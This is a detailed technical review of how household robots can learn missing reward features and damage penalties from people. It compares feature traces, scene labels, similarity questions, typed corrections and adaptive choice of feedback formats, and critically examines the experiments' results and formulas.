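The researchers then asked 12 people who had not used FERL before to teach it. Because of the pandemic, they worked online and dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. All had a technical background, and 11 were men. They watched a video, read a manual with examples of good and bad traces, and practised for ten minutes on a separate feature. They then gave ten traces each for the table, the laptop and the person.

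The novices' features had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of untrained networks. The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant ($p=0.096$), but a real difference could easily go undetected with only 12 participants, and the researchers expected novices to do somewhat worse. Participants generally thought they knew which traces to give and that the robot had learned the right feature. There was weaker evidence that they found the procedure easy. One wrote that they knew what they wanted to show but "found it frustrating doing that with a mouse".

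People who taught all three features better than average were more confident of their success, even before they saw the result. If this holds more generally, a robot could ask unsure teachers for more traces. Bobu and colleagues suggest letting people inspect a picture of the learned feature and decide whether to accept it.

The researchers next used the novices' features to learn rewards. When only one feature was missing, FERL still learned a better reward than the rival method learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm. When the whole reward had to be built from the novices' features, FERL had no reliable advantage. FERL was at a disadvantage because beginners had drawn its feature traces with a mouse, but it also had help from experts, who supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights. No novice in these tests took the robot through the whole process, from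 noticing a fault to teaching the feature and its weight.

A later system uses ordinary interventions to cover more of that process. *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 48 people worked with a robot on household tasks. When someone intervened, the robot learned a feature that described the failure and used it to change its behaviour. It performed better than a version that learned no features, and participants rated it better for workload, usability and trust. This supports adding features after an intervention, but it does not show whether traces are the best way to teach them, because the comparison was with a robot that learned no features.

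### Features that traces teach badly

Surface type, the feature that the box-pushing robot lacked, is harder to teach with traces than closeness to a laptop, because it changes abruptly. Suppose a person leads the robot from the middle of a rug to the bare floor, and 15 of the 21 recorded states are on the rug. The 15 rug states should all have the same value, and so should the 6 floor states. The definition of a trace allows equal values, but the ordering loss still falls whenever the network gives an earlier state a higher value than a later one. Of the 210 ordered pairs, 105 compare two rug states and 15 compare two floor states, so more than half of the training pairs push the network to give different values to states that should have the same value.

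The learned feature could then fade towards the edge of the rug, so that the robot treats crossing a corner as almost harmless. The person can reduce this problem by starting some traces close to the edge, since the equivalence loss gives all starting states the same value. They could also label individual states as on or off the rug. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may be cumbersome for discontinuous features such as strict limits. They add that a feature such as comfort can be so abstract that a person would not know what movement to make.

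Traces can also conflict. If one ends 20 cm from the laptop and another continues to 40 cm, the equivalence loss pushes both end points toward the same low value. But along the longer trace, the state at 20 cm should have a higher value than the one at 40 cm. The network can't fit both, so the robot may keep too little distance or too much. A teacher can avoid this by ending every trace where the feature stops mattering. The experts did this when they taught closeness to a person, using long traces in front of the person and shorter ones at the side.

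Even well-made traces can be ambiguous because of other objects in the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a cup next to the laptop and gave traces that led away from both, although the robot only had to avoid the laptop. They tried FERL and three networks of their own, and none learned from these traces that only the laptop mattered. All four gave high values to the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood.

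Their solution is to let the person move the object while the robot's path stays fixed. If someone slides the laptop away from the path until the path is acceptable, the cup cannot be the cause of the change, because it has not moved. One of the new networks learned roughly the right feature from these traces. Its input gives each object's position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop left changes the input in the same way as moving the hand right. FERL could not learn the feature from these traces, and two networks that had to learn the relations between objects marked too large an area as dangerous.

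Ngui and colleagues also tested a condition that FERL cannot learn from any movement. The robot had to avoid the laptop when it carried an open cup but not when it carried a closed one. They gave ordinary traces for the open cup and "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant, for the closed cup. FERL has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. Truthful labels conflict in the same way when the agent cannot perceive the surface type. Two of the new networks, which have this input, reduced the error for the closed cup almost to zero. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so the tests do not show whether other people would know when to move the robot and when to move the laptop.

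Their system uses a virtual robot, which also removes a practical risk of teaching by traces. To teach a robot not to hold coffee over a laptop, the person has to start the trace with the robot's hand above the laptop. An empty mug makes this safe, but some dangerous states can't be made harmless on a real robot.

### Several missing features and unclear corrections

A robot may lack more than one feature. Suppose it has no feature for laptops or for people, and someone pushes its arm away from both the laptop and themselves. The robot cannot explain the push, so it asks for traces. The person teaches closeness to the laptop, and the robot then updates only that feature's weight, attributing the whole push to the laptop. FERL, as published, does not check again whether the enlarged set of features explains the push. Bobu and colleagues suggest such a check for future work, for deciding whether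 to accept a new feature. Without it, the robot can learn about the second feature only if a later correction again leaves it with low confidence that its features explain the correction. The person may not need to make one soon, because a robot that avoids the laptop will also avoid anyone sitting in front of it.

FERL also assumes that people who intervene know which aspect of the task they are correcting, which Bobu and colleagues consider a fair assumption. It is plausible when someone stops the robot from carrying a mug over a laptop. It is less plausible when someone grabs the arm because a movement looked wrong, and realises only afterwards, or never, whether the problem was the speed, the height or the laptop. If the robot then asks for feature traces, they may teach whichever feature is easiest to demonstrate. After a false alarm, the difficulty is different, because the person knows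 what they were correcting but the robot already has the feature.

The experiments do not test this assumption, because the researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a three-dimensional picture of it in advance. In the earlier studies of corrections and demonstrations, participants also knew what they were supposed to change. Bobu and colleagues write that it remains to be tested whether people can teach features they know only implicitly, as they would have to when correcting a robot at home.

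*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recognises when features are missing and defines them without human input, using only a small number of demonstrations. Feature traces are also unnecessary when the robot already has the feature but the person's demonstrations neglected it. In that case, Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature and ask for another demonstration.

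## Teaching a concept with state labels, similarity questions and language

FERL learned from a few dozen carefully chosen numbers, but a household robot has to work from camera data, and some concepts are awkward to teach by moving the robot's arm. Researchers have therefore tried less physical kinds of input, such as labels on single scenes, judgements of which movements are alike, and ordinary sentences.

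### Labelling scenes

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, taught a robot concepts such as "near", "upright" and "above" from yes-or-no labels. The robot's input consists of point clouds, sets of points that a depth camera records on visible surfaces. A network that learns directly from point clouds needs thousands of labels. A simulator also provides each object's position, orientation and size, and a much smaller network can learn a concept from these few numbers.

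The person labels simulated scenes with two objects, giving each scene a 1 if the concept applies and a 0 if it does not. The small network learns from these labels and then labels 80,000 random scenes. A larger network learns the concept from the point clouds of those scenes, and from then on the robot needs only its camera.

The researchers compared this method with a network that learned directly from point clouds and the human labels. Half the test scenes were positive, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. With 500 labels, their method reached at least 80 percent for most of the nine concepts. The direct method eventually reached about 70 percent for "near" and two versions of "above". It did no better than guessing on the other six concepts, such as whether a mug is upright, which depend on an object's shape.

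An expert can label 100 scenes in two minutes, so 500 labels take about ten minutes. That is just over a second per label, compared with the ten seconds per answer assumed earlier for judging a robot's actions, presumably because the expert can judge a still scene with two objects at a glance.

The choice of scenes matters because positive examples are rare. For seven of the nine concepts, random scenes averaged only 8 positives per 100 negatives. The program therefore added scenes that the small network was unsure about, and slightly altered copies of scenes of the rarer kind. People could also arrange the scenes themselves, which gave more informative examples, and accuracy then levelled off after 200 to 300 scenes. At the speeds Bobu and colleagues measured, arranging 200 scenes takes 20 minutes, twice as long as labelling 500, although they suggest that teaching with arranged scenes might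 take less time overall.

An aid that took less effort was to ask the teacher three questions before the lesson, such as whether the sizes of the objects matter. If the answer is no, the program removes the sizes from the small network's input. The questions sped up learning for every concept, and they let the teacher do some of the input selection that the FERL researchers did by hand.

A program supplied all the labels in these experiments. When it gave wrong answers at random, the method tolerated error rates of up to about 10 percent but did much worse at 25 percent. Human mistakes are probably not random, because people are more likely to label a cup inconsistently when it is 30 cm from a laptop than when it is directly above the laptop.

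Yes-or-no labels work well for a feature with a definite edge, such as a rug, but less well for distance. If someone labels every cup within 30 cm of the laptop as "near", the labels don't train the network to rate 5 cm as nearer than 25 cm, whereas a trace gives that order directly.

### Asking which movements are alike

A person who labels scenes must already have one concept in mind. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement by showing people three paths of a robot arm and asking which two are most alike. Suppose that paths A and B pass a laptop at a safe distance on opposite sides, while path C follows A closely at first, then passes over the laptop. Someone who worries about spills will pair A with B, although A and C have more positions in common. This answer suggests that which side the arm passes on matters less to this person than something else that sets C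 apart. One answer does not identify that feature, but many answers about different paths narrow it down.

The robot uses the answers to train a network that turns each path $\xi$ into a short list of numbers, $\phi(\xi)$. Let $d$ be the squared distance between two such lists. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the loss is
$$\max\big(d(A,B)-d(A,C)+\alpha,\ 0\big)+\max\big(d(A,B)-d(B,C)+\alpha,\ 0\big).$$
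With a margin $\alpha$ of 1, the loss is zero when $d(A,C)$ and $d(B,C)$ are both at least 1 greater than $d(A,B)$. Over many questions, the network learns to ignore differences that do not affect people's answers.

The robot still has to learn what people want, so it asks which of two paths a person prefers and learns a reward from the short lists. One person may want the cup far from the laptop and another close to it, but the robot can use the same lists for both because the similarity questions aren't about which path is better.

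In simulation, each path of the arm consisted of 2,037 numbers. With 1,000 simulated answers, the method learned better rewards than all the alternatives, but with 100 it did no better than an untrained network. The researchers then asked ten people 100 questions each and combined the answers. The resulting lists predicted height above the table and distance from the laptop about twice as well as those from an untrained network. They also helped the robot learn the preferences of someone whose similarity answers it had not used, so a new owner might not have to answer these questions. If each question takes 20 seconds, 1,000 questions take about five and a half hours, or 33 minutes for each of ten people.

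The benefit was smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged the same paths differently from different camera angles, and some struggled when the two features conflicted. For example, if one path is high and close to the laptop, another low and close, and a third high and far away, no two are clearly the most similar. The researchers had also told participants that height and distance from the laptop were the features that mattered, so the study shows that similarity answers can convey two known concerns but does not test whether they can reveal a concern nobody has named.

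Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, regard similarity questions as a tedious extra task. They instead recorded which videos, sounds and head movements 25 people chose to try while customizing a small robot. Features learned from these choices helped the robot learn the preferences of 42 other people better than features learned without human input did. This method takes no extra effort from users, but the researchers assumed that every behaviour on offer did the task without errors, so the choices reflect taste and provide little information about damage.

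People can also compare situations with one named feature in mind. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ask people in which of two states the robot better respects a feature such as its distance from a laptop. A person may choose an empty mug near the laptop over a full one at the same distance. From such answers, the robot learns that distance matters more when the mug is full. In simulation, this method reached the same accuracy as competing methods with a tenth as many preference questions. It can handle the open and closed cups, which FERL could not, but only if the robot already has a feature for distance and can perceive how full the mug is.

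### Describing features in words

Early systems gave a language model the task instruction and asked which objects mattered. But the instruction "throw away the can" gives the model no reason to consider a laptop on the way. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, addressed this by looking for pairs of demonstrations that differ in ways the instruction doesn't explain. A language model then suggests hidden preferences that could explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics. If no suggestion is clearly best, the system asks the person.

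ALGAE, a 2024 system from Peng and colleagues, defines missing features from demonstrations. A language model compares a demonstration with the path the robot would have chosen, names one feature that explains the difference, and writes code to calculate that feature. The robot learns the feature's weight from the demonstrations and repeats the process if its path is still wrong. The researchers scored paths from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. When the missing feature was distance from a laptop, ALGAE scored 0.90 with new goals and 0.93 after the laptop had moved. Language models that proposed features without seeing a demonstration scored between 0.53 and 0.63. For distance from a person, ALGAE had no clear advantage. It also used the true features to decide when to stop repeating the process, which a robot in someone's home could not do.

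More recent systems combine demonstrations with what people say. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person demonstrates a path and says "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state are relevant, here the positions of the hand and the laptop. During training, the program adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers and penalizes the reward network if its output changes. A system that used the same sentences without marking the relevant numbers needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations.

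If the person says only "Stay away", the model infers what they meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 percent of the time. It marked 88 percent of the relevant numbers from these clarified instructions, and all of them when the instruction was clear from the start. For side effects, missing a relevant number matters more than marking an irrelevant one, because training discourages the robot from paying attention to unmarked numbers. Hwang and colleagues use a penalty instead of deleting the unmarked numbers, so the demonstrations can partly correct such mistakes.

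A feature can also be too specific. Someone who keeps coffee away from a laptop probably wants it kept away from a phone too. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer a broader aim from demonstrations, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive objects. The robot then uses the model to determine whether to treat a new object like the laptop or ignore it. In tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, the robot was more accurate than the next best method at predicting which of two paths a simulated person would prefer. The improvement was 7 percent in placing a mug and sweeping up a spill, and 20 percent in packing and storing tasks. But the breadth of the inferred aim varied unpredictably, and the system did not ask for help when it was unsure.

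*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that lets people add, generalize or remove a robot's features by typing corrections. After the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds distance from the laptop as a feature, extends it to all electronics, and removes a feature for a bowl that it classifies as irrelevant. The robot still learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

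The researchers tested FLEX on seven combinations of these edits in simple grid worlds. On the same scale from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while ALGAE, which can only add features, scored between 0.59 and 1.00. In separate tests of deciding on edits, FLEX made mistakes in 8.6 percent of attempts for additions, 5.7 percent for generalizations and 3.8 percent for removals. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. The experiments used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

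One test sequence shows how a missing feature can go unnoticed. A phone lies so close to a laptop that a robot avoiding the laptop also avoids the phone, so the owner sees nothing to correct. When the laptop is gone, the robot carries coffee over the phone.

Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for doing the task well, understanding what they meant and leaving other behaviour unchanged. FLEX learned the intended reward from their corrections combined with expert demonstrations on a physical arm. However, the researchers had chosen the preferences and showed participants the correct path beside the robot's own, so participants did not have to notice the danger themselves.

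### Teaching distance from a laptop

The methods ask for very different things when the missing feature is distance from a laptop:

| Input | What the person does | What the robot obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | Moves the arm away from the laptop about ten times | A scale of closeness |
| Scene labels | Labels about 500 simulated scenes as "near" or "not near" | A way to recognise "near" with its camera |
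| Similarity questions | Answers 100 questions, as do nine other people | Numbers that reflect distance, height and other concerns together |
| Language | Types a sentence and demonstrates the task | A named formula and its weight |

The effort these methods require can't be compared directly, because only the last method's input includes the demonstrations that set the weight. Ten traces is also a number chosen by researchers, not a measure of what every owner would need. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) likewise uses ten traces for each missing feature.

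A sentence is the quickest input, but unlike a trace, it usually leaves out how close is too close. In FLEX, the language model sets this limit when it writes the code. The model's instructions include an example for distance from a book, which adds up
$$\sum_t \max(0,\ 0.4-d_t),$$
where $d_t$ is the distance in metres at step $t$. If the model copies this formula for a laptop, a step at 10 cm counts for 0.3, one at 30 cm for 0.1, and one at 50 cm for nothing. An owner who wants 60 cm of clearance cannot get it from demonstrations alone, because raising the weight has no effect beyond 40 cm. FLEX also ignores the information about weight in a correction such as "Stay *even further* away".

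A person can answer similarity questions without naming a feature, which helps if they dislike how the arm moves near the laptop but can't explain why. But no single number in the result represents laptop distance, so the owner can't easily check whether the robot has learned to track it, and the robot can't ask permission to come closer. Scene labels are a middle option, since a person can mark scenes as uncomfortable without defining comfort. They would not help if the discomfort came from the arm's speed, which a still scene does not show.

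When people struggle to put a concern into words, a language model tends to supply a common one. FLEX works well for widely held preferences but not for personal or counterintuitive ones. If the owner wants coffee kept away from a wooden bowl because the bowl was a gift, the model may treat the bowl as irrelevant and remove its feature after a later complaint about the laptop, although it also receives the earlier corrections and might use them.

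Language is more useful when a concept is easy to describe but hard to demonstrate. A person can type a warning without holding coffee over a real laptop, though labelling scenes and answering similarity questions are equally safe in a simulator. A sentence can also state a condition, such as avoiding the laptop only when the cup is open, but the robot must still be able to perceive that condition. FLEX generalizes only over properties in its description of the scene, such as "electronic", so it could not follow this rule if the description omitted whether the cup was open. The owner could try to teach the robot to recognise open cups by labelling scenes, and then state the rule in words.

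## Choosing how much detail to ask for

A robot that can perceive vases and carpets still has to learn how much its owner minds each kind of damage. It could ask for a yes or no, a grade of severity, or a demonstration of safer behavior. These answers differ in how much they convey and how much work they take. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand and colleagues propose adaptive feedback selection, in which the robot chooses before each round of questions which situations to ask about and what kind of answer to request.

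The robot can request six kinds of answer:

| Format | What the person does | What the robot records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects one action | No harm or severe harm |
| Annotated approval | Also grades each rejected action as mild or severe | No harm, mild harm or severe harm |
| Correction | Stops a bad action and shows an acceptable one | No harm for the new action, severe harm for all others in that state |
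| Annotated correction | Also grades the action they stopped | The same, but with the person's grade for the stopped action |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | No harm for the chosen action, severe harm for the other |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | Severe harm for the robot's own planned action if it differs |

When the person gives no grade, the robot treats an unacceptable action as severe. The robot can therefore never learn from four of the six formats that an effect is mild.

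### Finding where the predictions were wrong

Damage usually depends on features of the situation, so the robot first groups states with similar features. One simulation is set in a city where the robot could damage grass. Each state's features are the surface and whether there is a puddle, and only three combinations occur: concrete, dry grass, and grass with a puddle. The researchers used three groups, so the grouping could match the true pattern of harm exactly. A household robot whose states have many irrelevant features would not have this advantage.

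The robot then asks more questions in groups where people's answers contradicted its predictions. It measures the contradiction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one set of proportions differs from another:
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{l} p(l)\,\log\frac{p(l)}{q(l)} .$$
Here $l$ stands for no harm, mild harm or severe harm. For a given state, $p(l)$ is the share of actions with that label in the answers, and $q(l)$ is the share in the robot's predictions. The divergence is zero when the shares are equal, and large when people often give a label that the robot predicted to be rare.

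In an example from Anand and colleagues, the robot has four possible actions in a state and predicts no harm from any of them, so the predicted shares are 1, 0 and 0. The person rejects one action, so the shares in the person's answers are 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The robot was wrong about this state, so it should ask more about states like it.

The formula gives an infinite divergence here because it divides 0.25 by a predicted share of zero. A program has to replace the zeros with small numbers, and their size affects the divergence. If mild and severe harm each get a predicted share of 0.01, the divergence is 0.60. With 0.001 each, it is 1.17.

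The robot compares the latest answers with the predictions it made before receiving them. Once it has trained on those answers, it may predict them correctly, so a comparison then would hide any earlier mistakes.

The robot divides its next questions among the groups in proportion to their average divergence, with at least one question per group. Suppose it can ask about ten states, and the average divergence is 0 for concrete, 0.2 for dry grass and 0.6 for grass with puddles. It will ask about one state with concrete, two with dry grass and seven with puddles.

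Comparing shares can miss a mistake about which action is harmful. If the person rejects a left turn and the robot had predicted severe harm only from a right turn, both sets of labels contain one "severe" among four, so the divergence is zero even though the robot would avoid the wrong action. The 2024 preprint of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* avoided this problem by comparing labels action by action. However, the formula needs probabilities, and severity labels are categories.

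The method also uses only labels, not plans, so a wrong prediction in a corner the robot never visits leads to as many questions as one on its usual route. Zhang and colleagues waste fewer questions this way, because they ask permission only about features that could change the best plan.

### Weighing information, effort and the chance of a reply

The robot picks the format $f$ with the highest score:
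$$U(f)=\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}} .$$
Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person will reply in format $f$, and $C(f)$ is the effort the reply takes them. $V_f$ is the average divergence between the person's answers and the robot's predictions after it has trained on those answers. The round number is $t$, $n_f$ is the number of replies so far in format $f$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.

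The published paper divides by $V_f$, which it calls the information gain of a format. This looks wrong, because dividing by information gain would favour the least informative format. *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, explains the division by defining $V_f$ as the mismatch that remains after learning, so a lower value is better.

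But a small remaining mismatch doesn't mean that the robot learned much. If the person approves ten actions that the robot already treated as safe, no mismatch remains, and the format gets the highest possible score even though the robot learned nothing new. $V_f$ also starts at zero for every format, so a literal implementation of the formula would divide by zero in the first round.

The workshop paper lists the values it used for effort and the chance of a reply:

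| Format | Chance of a reply | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.60 | 5 |
| Annotated correction | 0.65 | 6 |
| Annotated approval | 0.60 | 7 |
| Correction | 0.70 | 8 |
| Approval | 0.50 | 9 |

If $V_f$ is 0.3 for every format, the first part of the score is 0.40 for demonstrations, 0.36 for annotated corrections and 0.19 for approval. If $V_f$ for annotated corrections falls to 0.2, the first part of their score rises to 0.54, which is higher than that of demonstrations.

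These effort values are implausible. They imply that a yes or no is the most tiring answer and a demonstration the least tiring, and that grading an action is easier than leaving it ungraded. Participants in the later robot-arm study found approval the easiest format and demonstrations the hardest.

The second part of the score encourages the robot to try formats it has seldom used. In round ten, it adds 1.52 to a format with one reply and 0.68 to a format with five. That gap is much larger than the example's differences in the first part of the score, so early on the robot mostly rotates through the formats.

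The method aims to save people effort by matching the feedback format to the situation. Anand and colleagues describe an owner who would give detailed corrections when the robot encounters a fragile vase but only quick approvals during routine movements. The algorithm achieves this only in part, because it requests the same format for every state in a round, and every round includes at least one state from each group. A round of corrections near vases therefore also includes a correction somewhere harmless.

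The robot stops asking questions when it has used up its query budget, or when the divergence between the recorded labels and its latest predictions falls below a threshold in every state. The designer sets the threshold, and a lower one means more questions. In the simulations, the robot did about as well with the threshold rule as with the full budget of 400 queries, and it used fewer queries.

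The rule tests whether the robot can reproduce the labels it has recorded, but those labels may not match what the person thinks. If an owner mildly dislikes tracks on the grass and rejects an action that leaves them, the robot records severe harm under the approval format. Once the robot predicts severe harm on all grass, the divergence is zero and the robot stops asking.

A missing feature causes the opposite problem. The robot predicts the most likely category instead of an average penalty, so if a box-pushing robot cannot perceive surface type and most of the labelled pushes were harmless, it will predict no harm for every push. The labels for pushes on the rug will keep contradicting this prediction, so the robot will keep asking about pushes until the budget runs out. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat such persistent disagreement as a warning, but adaptive feedback selection has no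 step that does so.

### Grades in the simulations

In the simulated city, a room with vases, and a box-pushing task, the adaptive method caused about as much damage as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included always requesting the format that takes the least effort, always requesting the one most likely to get a reply, asking about random states, and choosing formats by estimating how reliably the person answers in each. In the workshop paper's version of the vase room, where some damage was unavoidable, a robot using the last of these methods broke an average of 0.8 vases with mild harm and 5.1 with severe harm per run. A robot using the adaptive method broke 0.7 and 1.3.

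Avoiding damage took time. In the city, the robot's average task cost was 36.1 when it ignored side effects, 51.4 with perfect knowledge of the penalties, and 64.8 with the adaptive method. The adaptive method's cost was therefore 26 percent higher than with perfect knowledge, although Anand and colleagues write that the method does not affect task performance substantially. Some of the extra cost may come from mild effects that the robot had recorded as severe. The preprint reports a lower cost in the city (49.2) but a higher one in the room with vases (63.0, compared with 52.7 in the published version), so the results seem sensitive to details of the set-up.

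The preprint also compares the formats one at a time. Approval and annotated approval performed about equally well, and both needed many answers. This might suggest that severity grades are not worth asking for. The workshop paper's figures point to another explanation. They show the percentage of actions for which the robot predicted the right severity, in tasks where it could avoid all damage:

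| Format | Vases | Box-pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 70.8% | 61.6% |
| Approval | 73.9% | 61.6% |
| Annotated approval | 73.9% | 61.6% |
| Correction | 83.0% | 70.5% |
| Annotated correction | 100% | 92.3% |
| Adaptive selection | 95.7% | 83.7% |

In box-pushing, the robot scored the same with demonstrations, approval and annotated approval. It did not correctly identify any mild or severe effects with any of them. Its other scores match what it would get by predicting "no harm" for every action if 61.6 percent of the actions were harmless. Adding grades to approval made no difference because the robot had apparently learned nothing about harm with or without them. The robot asked about random actions, so it would have received few grades if few of those actions were harmful.

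Grades made a large difference to corrections. A correction shows the robot that its action was bad, so there is always some harm to grade. Without a grade, the robot records that harm as severe and can never predict a mild effect. The robot identified every mild effect in the vase task when corrections included grades.

Annotated corrections alone also gave more accurate predictions than adaptive selection in both tasks. If an owner is willing to watch the robot and grade its mistakes, switching between formats may only make it learn less. The benefit of switching is that it reduces supervision for owners who don't want to supervise all the time.

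The robot did not always need to predict severity accurately. In box-pushing, the adaptive robot never identified a severe effect correctly, yet it caused no damage when it carried out its plans. It could avoid all harm by wrapping the box, which cost one unit, so it only had to predict that pushing an unwrapped box was bad.

A robot can also label most states correctly and still be useless. In the video game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers used the direction of a player's gaze as feedback, which takes no extra effort. The robot labelled 98.7 percent of states correctly but identified none of the dangerous ones. About 300,000 states were harmless and 4,000 were dangerous, so a robot that never predicted danger would get the same score.

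Combining two formats usually helped, but the better order varied. In box-pushing, the robot did better when demonstrations came before corrections, but in the room where it could not avoid breaking vases, corrections had to come first. A household robot's designer could hardly know the right order in advance, which is a reason to let the robot choose.

### Thirty people and a robot arm

Anand and colleagues then tested the method with 30 people, aged 18 to 72, and a physical arm that carried a plush toy and a rigid box across a table with obstacles. Hitting a fragile object, such as a glass vase, counted as severe harm with the box and mild harm with the toy. Hitting a sturdy object counted as mild harm with the box and no harm with the toy.

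Participants first practised four formats: approval, corrections, ranking and demonstrations. They rated how likely they were to answer in each format and how much effort it took, and the robot used these ratings when choosing its questions. Each participant then taught the robot four times, as it used different methods of choosing questions in varying order. After each lesson, participants watched the robot do the task.

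They also filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a common questionnaire about how demanding a task is, including mental effort, physical effort and frustration. In this study each scale ran from 1 ("very low") to 7 ("very high").

| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty | Average workload |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice of states and formats | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Estimate of the person's reliability in each format | 5.00 | 2.64 |
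| Adaptive choice of states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Random states, adaptive choice of formats | 11.55 | 2.26 |

The paper reports no statistical test of the penalties, but its standard errors, 1.21 for the full method and 1.57 for random states, allow a rough check. Even if the two penalties varied in opposite directions from person to person, the gap between them would be 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the full method and demonstrations alone is even less likely to be.

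The full method's advantage over the reliability estimate is much less certain. The standard error with the reliability estimate was zero, so the robot apparently got a penalty of 5 after every lesson. The difference of 1.17 is about one standard error, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in three. Results with the full method also varied widely between people. Given the average and the standard error, at least one participant's robot must have received a penalty of about 15, three times as much as with the reliability estimate.

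The study compared choosing among four formats with using only demonstrations, which had been the weakest format in the earlier simulations. It therefore shows that choosing is better than using a poor format, but not that it is better than using corrections throughout.

Approval was the easiest format, with an average workload of 2.11, and demonstrations were the hardest, with 2.62. This was the only significant difference between formats. Both are low on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and participants gave these ratings after only four practice questions per format. The difference might grow over an evening of teaching, as moving an arm becomes tiring, or shrink as people get used to it.

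Anand and colleagues conclude that adaptive questions reduce workload, but the only significant difference in workload among the four ways of choosing questions was between random states and the reliability estimate, neither of which was the full method. Random states produced the lowest workload but also the most damage, so a lower workload did not necessarily mean more useful teaching.

Participants' opinions of the robot were also mixed. On a nine-point scale, they rated its competence at 7.04 after lessons with the full method, significantly higher than with random states or demonstrations alone, but not significantly higher than with the reliability estimate. They also rated how well its questions matched their own views on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 3.79 for the choice of formats and 3.14 for the choice of states. The researchers take these ratings as a sign that people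 found the questions relevant, but both averages are below the midpoint. The average for states is about two standard errors below it, so people tended to disagree that the robot had asked about the right situations.

The text of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* reports that participants trusted the robot more after teaching it with the full method. But the description of the trust chart on the journal's website says trust fell for all four ways of choosing questions. The publisher produces such descriptions with the help of AI, so this one may be wrong. The text gives neither averages nor a statistical test for trust, so the evidence is weak either way.

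The study included neither annotated format, which is its most important omission for the question of detail. Participants could reject a collision but couldn't call it mild, and the robot recorded every rejection as severe. The study measured the effort of saying yes or no and of moving an arm, but not the effort or benefit of grading harm.

### Describing a kind of situation

A person can also give more detail by making one judgement about many situations. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) calls this descriptive feedback. The person assigns a value to a set of features of states and actions, in effect telling the robot how good or bad "state-action pairs like these" are. For example, an owner might set a penalty of 10 for pushing a box over any rug and 5 for pushing it over any doormat.

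In Saisubramanian and colleagues' box-pushing task, those two descriptions would give the robot the whole penalty function, whereas it needed about 500 answers about random actions to greatly reduce the damage. A description covers as many situations as permission to change a feature does, and it also conveys how bad the change is. It only works if the robot has the features the person refers to.

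Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of feedback: descriptions, ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and comparisons between two descriptions. They trained agents in ten simulated environments, including walking bodies, a robot arm and motorway driving. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally led to the best behaviour, although demonstrations were better for a simulated swimmer. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, rewards learned from descriptions stayed closer to the true reward than those learned from ratings or comparisons.

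A program supplied all this feedback, in a way that favoured descriptions. To produce them, it sorted states and actions into up to 10,000 small groups and gave the agent the average true reward of each. A rating scored a stretch of up to 50 steps on a ten-point scale, so the agent had to work out which steps had been good. No owner could supply exact values for thousands of computer-generated groups, which may not match any category a person would recognise, such as "on the rug". The researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people is difficult.

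Their results also show why a study of labels should measure what the robot does. The match between a learned reward and the true one poorly predicted how well the agent performed. A simulated humanoid, for example, came close to expert performance with rewards that matched poorly. Using more kinds of feedback did not reliably improve performance. Averaging the rewards from all six kinds worked as well as the best single kind for one simulated runner, but no better than a typical single kind for a simulated walker.

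### When a grade is worth asking for

A severity grade is useful to a planner only if it can change the plan, as the earlier example with three routes showed. In the adaptive method's city simulation, each step adds 1 to the robot's total penalty, a mild effect adds 5 and a severe effect adds 10, and the robot minimizes the total. Suppose there is one patch of dry grass on its route, and driving over it is a single mild effect. If going round takes 3 extra steps, the robot avoids the grass whether it rates the harm as mild or severe. If going round takes 12, the robot crosses in either case. The grade matters only for detours of between 5 and 10 extra steps. For a detour of 7, a robot that wrongly rates the harm as severe goes round, which adds 7 to the total when crossing would have added 5.

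Grades matter more when every route does damage. Without them, a robot may choose a route with a severe effect over an equally long one with a mild effect, and do 5 units worse on every trip.

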